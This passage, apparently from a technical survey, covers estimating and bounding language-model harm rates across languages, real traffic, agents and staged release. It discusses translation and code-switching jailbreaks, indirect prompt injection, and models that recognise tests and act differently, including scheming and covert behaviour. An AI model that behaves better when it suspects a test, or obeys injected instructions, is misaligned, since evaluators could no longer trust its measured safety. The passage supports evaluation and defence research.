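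All seven languages have a great deal of written text, so the table is little evidence about languages with less, such as Yoruba. Pooled figures are even less informative because they can hide differences between languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless-response rate of 99.53% on the company's own app across the same seven languages. If each language had equal weight, the remaining 0.47% could mean a harm rate of 3.3% in one language and zero in the other six. Without the app's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the harmless rate was 94.67%. This gap of nearly five percentage points is larger than any difference between languages in the table, so a multilingual test should use the same system prompt that will be used in the product.

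Comparisons across developers show small average gaps between languages and a few large ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages, one quarter of them English, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Two models had perfect safety scores on both sets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other 12 scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set than in English. Because the full set includes English, the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger than the published difference. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, published scores of 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall imply about 0.49 outside English. Two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o did slightly better on the full set than in English. English scores ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across models, so the choice of model mattered far more than the language.

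Recent tests that include low-resource languages also find much less harm than tests did in 2023. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) compared English with four such languages and found the least harm in English for every model. But harmful responses were generally rare, and the differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model. The paper concludes that translation alone no longer gets past safeguards. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that also process images, found that attacks succeeded only marginally more often outside high-resource languages.

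Small test sets can make individual languages look worse or better than they are. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe responses in English but some in every other language tested. The highest reported rate was 24% in Yoruba, or six responses out of 25. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate is about 9% to 45%, which does not account for errors by the small automatic judge. No Yoruba speaker had checked the judge's verdicts.

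Summary statistics can exaggerate differences between languages too. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports that safety verdicts agree across 12 South Asian languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12, the figure could be this low even if any two languages usually agree. For example, if each response independently had an 84% chance of a safe verdict, all 12 verdicts would agree for about 12% of prompts, while any two would agree for 73%. The benchmark also finds that the share of safe responses varies by more than 17% between languages, which is more direct evidence of a gap.

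### Three explanations for a gap

Vij and colleagues found responses in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili that opened with a warning and then gave partial instructions. Some English responses to privacy prompts had the same fault. The warnings show that the model detected the danger, so better recognition alone would not fix these responses. Other unsafe responses in a language with a high harm rate may occur because the model fails to recognise harmful requests in that language.

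The judge may also be less accurate in that language. Suppose 2% of responses are harmful in both English and another language. In English the judge misses 10% of the harmful responses and flags 1% of the safe ones, so it reports a harm rate of 2.8%. In the other language it misses 30% and flags 6%, so it reports 7.3%. The gap of 4.5 percentage points comes entirely from the judge's errors. A judge that misses more harmful responses in the other language without flagging more safe ones would instead hide a real gap.

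Automatic judges do make errors of this size. In the joint test, the judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. The figure for Kiswahili was no more than 5%, so a language's resource level is a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. The judge's most common error was to accept a response because it began with a warning. Depending on the judge, an attack by translation can appear to succeed almost always or almost never, as the 96.0% and 2.7% in the section on adversarial prompts showed.

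Classifiers that support many languages solve only part of this problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* lists guard models (classifiers that screen prompts and responses) covering 17 and 119 languages, but much of their non-English training data is safety data machine-translated from English, which can miss what counts as harmful locally. A request treated as harmful elsewhere can also be harmless locally. One prompt in the joint test was meant to check whether a model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poems. The Cantonese annotators applied Canadian law, under which that copyright expired in 2016, so a helpful response would have been harmless.

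A third possibility is that the response is too poor to be harmful, which makes a language look safer than it is. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* found that language affected how often responses were nonsensical or irrelevant, but not whether they were harmful. The joint test also found more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests of free-form responses in such languages often count basic grammatical failure as safety.

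Any protection that comes from a model's incompetence in a language disappears as models improve. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests in some language but only a quarter of those responses are usable, so its harm rate is 10%. If the next version complies just as often and 90% of its responses are usable, the rate rises to 36%, even though the safety training works as well as before. Models have quickly become more competent in low-resource languages. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page listed scores of 46.1% to 78.9% for its models on a Yoruba translation of MMLU. The 2026 page lists scores of 87.0% to 98.5%, but these were measured at the models' highest reasoning effort, which may account for part of the rise.

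To separate the three explanations, a developer can have native speakers sort responses into refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers and unusable text, then compare their labels with the judge's to see how much of the gap comes from the judge. The developer can also ask the model, in the same language, whether each request is harmful, to check whether it can identify the harm. Counting refusals is not enough. The review of low-resource languages describes a test in 12 Indic languages where requiring a fixed output format increased refusals but did not prevent jailbreaks.

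### A bound for mixed traffic

A developer who knows each language's share of traffic can combine the rates as in the earlier formula for categories of prompts. Suppose 90% of prompts are in English, 9% in other languages that training covered well, and 1% in a language that it barely covered. If the harm rates are 0.01%, 0.02% and 5%, then

H(Q) = 0.90 × 0.01% + 0.09 × 0.02% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.061%

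The barely covered language contributes 0.05 percentage points to the overall harm rate, or 82% of all harm. The overall rate still looks low, and a test on prompts drawn from Q would include few prompts in that language.

Whether this happens depends on how much more harmful the policy is in that language. If a language has a share q of traffic and its harm rate is r times the average rate elsewhere, its share of all harm is

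qr / (qr + 1 − q)

With q = 1%, the language accounts for more than half of the harm only if r is above 99. With Deng and colleagues' ratio of about three, it would account for 3%. But r can be large when the policy is very safe in the other languages. For example, r is 100 if the rate is 1% in this language and 0.01% in all the others.

In practice the developer has test results instead of known rates. The next table assumes that the tests found no harmful responses. Each of the three limits uses δ = 0.05/3 in the zero-failure formula, so that all three hold at once with 95% confidence.

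| Language group | Share of traffic | Test prompts | Upper limit on harm rate | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 15,000 | 0.027% | 0.025 points |
| Other well-covered languages | 9% | 3,000 | 0.14% | 0.012 points |
| Barely covered language | 1% | 100 | 4.0% | 0.040 points |

The bound on H(Q) is the sum of the contributions, about 0.077%. More than half of it comes from the language with 1% of traffic, only because the developer has tested that language so little. Another 900 prompts in that language, again with no harmful responses, would lower the bound to 0.041%. Another 900 in English would lower it by less than 0.002 percentage points.

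If the developer runs no tests in that language, the upper limit on its harm rate is 100%, which adds one percentage point to the overall bound. The overall figure is an average over users, but people who write in the barely covered language face the harm rate for that language. A developer who wants to protect them should report the limit for each language separately. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% in each of ten languages at once takes 528 prompts per language with no harmful responses, compared with 299 for a single language.

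Each test has to resemble what speakers of the language send, and a translated English test may not. Prompts can also switch between languages or use a different script for a language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lists both among the ways to weaken safeguards. These prompts need their own category.

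### Adding data in each language

Adding prompts in a new language to training limits the harm rate in that language, as it does for attack prompts, but only weakly if those prompts are a small share of P. If the language makes up 1% of P, an overall harm rate of 0.1% on P still allows a rate of 10% in that language. Raising the share enough to lower this limit much is impractical for dozens of languages at once.

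Safe RLHF gives harmful responses positive costs and safe responses negative ones, so safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average (safety compensation). A constraint on the average cost may therefore put no useful limit on harm in a new language. If 1% of responses were in the new language and all of them scored +5, an average of −10 in the other languages would keep the overall average at −9.85. A separate constraint for each language, with its own λ, would prevent offsetting between languages but not within one.

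The cost model also has to work in the new language. If it scores harmful Yoruba responses as safe, training on Yoruba prompts will not make those responses rarer, and the constraint will appear to hold. The new data should therefore include responses labelled by Yoruba speakers, to train and check the cost model.

The improvement could be much larger than these guarantees if a few examples help the model apply what it learned in English. The rates in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* are well below the 79% from 2023, which the paper calls consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. But the two tests used different models, so the drop doesn't show how much the added data contributed. A direct test would train copies of one model with 0, 100 and 1,000 labelled prompts per language, leave some languages out of the training, and have native speakers judge the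 responses in every language.

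## Real users' prompts and re-testing after release

Researchers, annotators or other language models wrote most of the prompts in the tests described so far. Once a model is in use, its developer can estimate H(Q) for the real Q by measuring harm in a random sample of users' conversations with it, and can repeat the measurement when the traffic or the policy changes.

### Harm rates on ordinary traffic

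The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an automatic grader to measure how often random ChatGPT responses by GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from March 2026, contained harmful content. The table compares these rates with the same model's results on Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.

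| Category | Harmful, random real traffic | Harmful, Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.110% | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 0.063% | 21.0% |
| Hate | 0.039% | 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.016% | 2.9% |
| Violence | 0.014% | 16.9% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.012% | 3.4% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.011% | 0.0% |
| Extremism | 0.005% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 0.004% | 1.3% |

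The rates on real traffic add up to 0.27%, so the grader flagged at most one response in 365 for any of these harms, which is still up to 2.7 million per billion. The true rate for all ChatGPT users could be higher, because the sample left out temporary chats, business customers, conversations with attachments and people who don't let OpenAI use their data. Someone with a harmful request may be more likely than others to use a temporary chat.

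The ratio between the two columns varies widely by category. The rate on Challenging Prompts is about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. In two categories, the hard prompts produced no harmful responses but real traffic did. The hard prompts were also a poor guide to whether a new model would do better or worse than the last one. In 13 cases, the real rate of some harm changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, and the hard prompts predicted the direction correctly in only seven.

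OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on its Production Benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic". In the GPT-5 system card, it describes this set as multilingual, made up mostly of multi-turn conversations, and deliberately harder than the older standard set.

Choosing prompts on which existing models fail also favours the next model. Suppose an old and a new model each respond harmfully to 1% of prompts, but to different ones. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one never, although neither is safer overall. In OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the share of safe responses about illicit behaviour rose from 74% to 97% on real prompts chosen from the previous voice model's weak spots. Choosing the prompts this way may explain part of the improvement.

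The same system card compares real prompts with synthetic ones that OpenAI generated from its safety policies. GPT-Live-1 responded safely to 91% of the synthetic prompts about emotional reliance but only 82% of the real ones. For mental health, it responded safely to 84% of the synthetic prompts and 90% of the real ones. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often more ambiguous and have longer histories, while synthetic prompts cover rare dangers that a sample of real ones may miss.

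### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' main proposal is to test a new model on real users' conversations before release. They take conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next response. They use the share of these responses that are harmful to forecast the rate after release.

This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases above. Its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, mainly because many rates hardly changed. Its largest error was for responses in which the model used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2.

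To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's time and from its own. The policy and the test set-up were the same, so any difference came from the prompts. The comparison directly measured the effect of a change from P to Q, and that effect was fairly small. If the test set-up had matched the real product, the largest forecasting error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The result covers two successive models in one product, and the team warns that it might not hold if a model gained substantially new abilities or tools.

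Outside researchers rarely have access to recent traffic. Forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. OpenAI notes that chats volunteered for WildChat may not represent more sensitive uses.

### Long conversations

In a conversation, the prompt for each response is everything that came before it, including the model's own replies. Q therefore depends partly on the policy, and a new model changes Q even if users behave as before. For example, if a policy makes a concession early in a conversation, its later prompts will contain that concession. A constraint on responses to single messages does not cover prompts that include earlier replies.

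*SafeMT* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, finds that harmful responses generally increase with the number of turns in all the models tested. For Gemma-3, the increase was already large between a single prompt and a two-turn dialogue. Reminding the models of the safety policy during the dialogue helped.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tests models in conversations of 101 messages, in which a second model plays a user who keeps pursuing a harmful goal. The tested models' rates of safe responses started high and then declined. The share of the simulated user's messages that looked safe generally increased, so a filter that checked only the latest message would have had less to detect. The study does not attribute the decline to length alone, since the simulated user was also persistent.

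These conversations were adversarial, so they don't show how much harm occurs late in ordinary long chats. A random sample of real turns includes long conversations in proportion to how common they are, so the average harm rate can be low even if the rate in long conversations is higher. A developer can check for this by calculating the harm rate separately for early and late turns.

### From refusing to acting

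An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send emails, edit files or transfer money. Its prompts contain descriptions of the tools and the text they return, and its output includes actions. If a model refuses a request in chat, that is only weak evidence that it will refuse the same request when it can use tools to carry it out.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version and a version in which the model could call tools. The researchers then used simple rules to check the tool calls for 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data or bypassing an approval.

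| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Same, with safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B's refusals in chat were a poor guide to whether it would make an unsafe tool call. It made one for 52% of the requests it had refused and, based on the table's figures, about 62% of those it had not. For Llama the difference was larger, at 23% and about 48%. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, which makes it look safest, but every one of those calls was unsafe. False alarms explain little of the gap, since the rules flagged at most 3.4% of harmless runs. However, the tool versions of the requests named specific tools,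 so the wording changed along with the setting.

Gupta and colleagues tested fairly old open models, but *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports a gap between text and tool calls in every frontier model it tested. Newer results suggest that the size of the gap now differs greatly between models. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six recent models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one task, a robot has to put everything that needs cooling into a fridge for laboratory reagents, and one item is a *Salmonella* culture. Episodes ended in the hazardous action 14% of the time when the models answered a chat question about what the robot should do, and 47% of the time when they controlled a simulated robot arm.

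The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, which rose by 65 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. In chat it was as safe as the two GPT models, which stayed at or below 10% in every setting, so the chat test could not have predicted the difference. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, although a rise of up to 8 points is within the margin of error.

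Models often act unsafely even after recognizing the danger. In 73% of the unsafe episodes in SayDo, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that models retain much of their internal information about harmfulness when tools are present, but turn it into refusals differently. Much of this change appears as soon as the prompt lists a tool, before anyone asks the model to use it.

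Training on text sometimes carries over to actions. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training on written refusals made three models less likely to call a tool in response to a harmful request. The share of such requests that led to a call fell by 61.5 percentage points for Mistral-Nemo-12B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 19.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, and the same recipe did not transfer cleanly to every model. Having the cost model score tool calls and their effects would be a more direct approach for a constrained method such as Safe RLHF, because the limit would then apply to actions too.

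Agents can also look safe because they complete few tasks of any kind. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-operating agents in situations where the harm was visible only on the screen. Proprietary models carried out the harmful action far less often than open-weight ones. But three of the five proprietary models completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the matching harmless tasks, compared with at least 91.8% for the open-weight and flagship models.

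In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), some agents that operate phones accepted a harmful task and refused only partway through. A test of only the first step would underestimate how often these agents refuse, but they may already have done something harmful before they refuse. Four open models in the study never refused.

Text from tools creates a further risk because an attacker may have written it, even when the user is honest. A web page or email can contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's automated prompt injection attacks failed against GPT-6 Astra 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If independent attempts each succeeded 0.21% of the time, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 attempts.

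### When a model can tell a test from real use

A test can use well-chosen requests and still be unrepresentative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of the prompts it takes for tests and to 1% of all others. If it recognises 99% of the test prompts, the measured harm rate is about 0.11%. If it mistakes 5% of real prompts for tests, the harm rate in use is about 0.96%. A larger test would make the 0.11% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

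Current models can distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. The cues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

These figures measure what the model can recognise when asked, not how often it thinks about tests unprompted. In 26.8% of runs on a set of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, but it did so in only 0.018% of real conversations. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements that found internal activity consistent with test recognition in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of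 a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a case in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

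More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. When GPT-5.2 continued real conversations under Williams and colleagues' method, it classified 5.1% of the results as tests, about the same share as for real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in its developers' safety tests as on users' prompts, except in the jailbreak test. The developers caution that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

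Britain's AI Security Institute compares its tests with records of its staff's use of a coding agent. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out, however, that many dangerous behaviours could occur only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A model given such a task therefore has good reason to suspect a test, even if the details are realistic.

### Testing a fresh sample of traffic

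If a developer tests a model on held-out prompts drawn at random from last week's traffic and people judge the responses, the resulting bound on harm applies to last week's users.

The main requirement is human labels on real prompts, which low harm rates make expensive. At the rates in the first table, 3,000 random responses would contain about eight harmful ones across all nine categories, and 0.3 in non-violent wrongdoing. A developer who wants a figure for each category therefore needs an automatic grader to check hundreds of thousands of responses. People can review the responses it flags, but they also have to look for harm it missed. If they read 3,000 unflagged responses and find nothing, the grader could still be missing harm in 0.1% of traffic, which is more than a third of the total rate that OpenAI's grader reported.

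Detecting a change in the harm rate is harder than setting a limit on it. Suppose the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and people label 2,000 random responses. The expected number of harmful responses rises from two to four. If the developer raises an alarm at six or more, false alarms occur less than 2% of the time, but the test detects the doubling only 21% of the time.

A developer who repeats the test every week for a year and wants 95% confidence that all 52 limits hold has to divide the 5% chance of error by 52. A limit of 0.1% then requires about 6,900 responses with no harm each week, instead of 2,995.

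Even a very accurate weekly test detects harm only after it has occurred. If a service gives ten million responses a day and the share of harmful responses rises from 0.1% to 0.5% just after one test, users receive about 280,000 extra harmful responses before the next test.

### Which changes a developer can repair

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied what happens to a certificate when conditions change. Their systems have a gate, which returns an output only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstains or hands the case to a person. Precision is the share of returned outputs that are correct, and coverage is the share of cases in which the gate returns an output. The certificate states that precision is at least a given level, here 90%.

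One experiment used a classifier that sorts users' requests by what they want. When out-of-scope requests, which fit none of its categories, rose to 30% of traffic, the old gate's precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the labelled data by the exact change in the mix of requests brought precision back to 93.5%, but the gate then returned an output in only 45.5% of cases. When the team had to estimate the change, the gate returned an output in 68.7% of cases, but precision was only 86.7%, below the target. Reweighting can therefore restore precision if the developer knows the new mix, but the gate then returns an output much less often.

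The second type of change, a concept shift, turned some correct outputs into errors without changing the requests, so reweighting cannot repair it. With a 5% change, new labels restored precision to 91.3% but reduced coverage to 51.7%. With a 10% change, the new labels never yielded a certificate, so the gate returned nothing. An agent faces a similar change if one of its tools starts to behave differently.

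The monitor, which labelled 5% of traffic and checked for a change at 40 points, was too slow to prevent the damage. It detected a 2.5% change of the second type within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If each probe was one labelled request, the gate had handled about 40,000 requests by the 2,000th probe, and the change could have made up to 1,000 of the outputs wrong.

The number of labels needed also depends on how close the system's error rate is to the limit. With a limit of 10% and a true error rate of 5%, a system needs 179 labelled outputs to have an 80% chance of passing the gate. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 labelled outputs per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%. Priye and colleagues did not test a limit on harmful chat responses, but the same binomial calculation applies, so a policy that barely meets its limit will often fail to renew its certificate.

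### Limiting how far a new policy can depart from a safe one

The methods above measure harm. *Conformal Policy Control* instead restricts a new policy before users receive its responses. The developer needs a policy already known to be safe, such as an earlier release, and labelled examples of its responses. The method then limits how many times more probable any response may be under the deployed policy than under the safe one:

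deployed probability / safe probability ≤ β

With a small β, the deployed policy is almost the same as the safe one. As β grows, the deployed policy approaches the new one. In practice, the system generates candidate responses and rejects some of them at random, with a chance that depends on how probable each response is under the two policies.

The cap limits harm for the same reason that the density-ratio bound does, but the ratio applies to responses instead of prompts. If the safe policy's harm rate is 0.1% and β is 5, the deployed policy's rate cannot exceed 0.5%. The method can often allow a larger β than this bound would, because it estimates the harm at each β by reweighting the safe policy's labelled responses. It starts with the smallest β and chooses the last value before that estimate, plus a safety adjustment, first exceeds the limit.

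The guarantee covers the expected loss, so it is another limit on an average. It also assumes that the environment stays the same. The developer knows exactly how the new policy's probabilities differ from the old one's, but not how users will change. If users start sending other prompts, the cap may no longer keep harm within the limit, and the method doesn't detect when this happens. The developer would need to collect new labelled responses from the safe policy on the new prompts. The experiments covered medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological sequences, so they don't show how well the method limits harmful responses in chat.

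### Staged release

A developer can also limit the damage from an undetected problem by releasing a model to a few users first. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose approving an AI system for a particular setting and a limited period, based on a structured argument that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Extending the period would require a new assessment, and auditors could revoke the approval earlier if new evidence undermined the argument.

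A first stage with no severe failures is weaker evidence about the next stage than it may seem. By the rule of three, if N responses include no severe failure, the failure rate could still be about 3/N. A second stage with ten times as many responses could then produce about 30 severe failures, however large N is. Even this estimate requires the developer to check every response in the first stage, or at least be sure of noticing any severe failure.

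The users may also change between stages. OpenAI began with a restricted internal deployment of GPT-6 Astra, then gave employees wider access to it as a coding agent, and used that experience to design its monitoring for the public release. But employees give a model different tasks than the public does, and few of them try to misuse it. Clymer and colleagues note that users may together put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did. A later stage can therefore bring attacks that did not appear in earlier ones.

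If a stage goes badly, the developer can withdraw the model or return to the previous one, which limits the harm to what happened during that stage. The developer can do this only while it controls access, because nobody can recall every copy once the weights are public.

### Safety while the developer collects data

Developers often use feedback from one version of a model to train the next. If that feedback comes from real users, some of them receive responses from policies still in training. A guarantee on the final policy, such as the one from HC-RLHF's held-out test, doesn't cover those responses.

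Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that keeps every policy within the limit while it collects data. Methods with a Lagrange multiplier, like Safe RLHF, can exceed the limit for a time while the multiplier adjusts. The new method instead maximises

helpfulness + η · ln(margin)

where the margin is the distance between the policy's average harmlessness and the required minimum, and η is a small positive constant. As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, which pushes training away from the boundary. The push is proportional to η/margin, so it is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.1.

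The method calculates a cautious estimate of the margin from people's judgements of whether individual responses are safe. It also compares the current policy's responses with those of slightly altered copies to find which changes would help. Each update is small enough to stay within the limit even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the current policy and all the altered copies meet the limit throughout training. In their experiments, the method stayed within the limit throughout. The comparison method, which uses a multiplier, repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best possible reward.

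The theorem requires a large amount of human feedback. To get within ε of the best policy, the number of judgements grows as

1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷

where d is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term doesn't depend on d, but it is the larger one only if ε is below 1/d⁵. With just 1,000 parameters, that means an ε below 10⁻¹⁵, so for a language model the second term dominates at any realistic accuracy. The small language-model experiment shows that the approach can work with less feedback, but the theorem does not then guarantee the result.

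The limit also applies to an average over a fixed distribution of starting prompts, and training has to begin with a policy that already meets it. If a new group of users brings different prompts, the developer has to show again that the starting policy meets the limit. This requires people to label responses to those prompts before training can safely begin.
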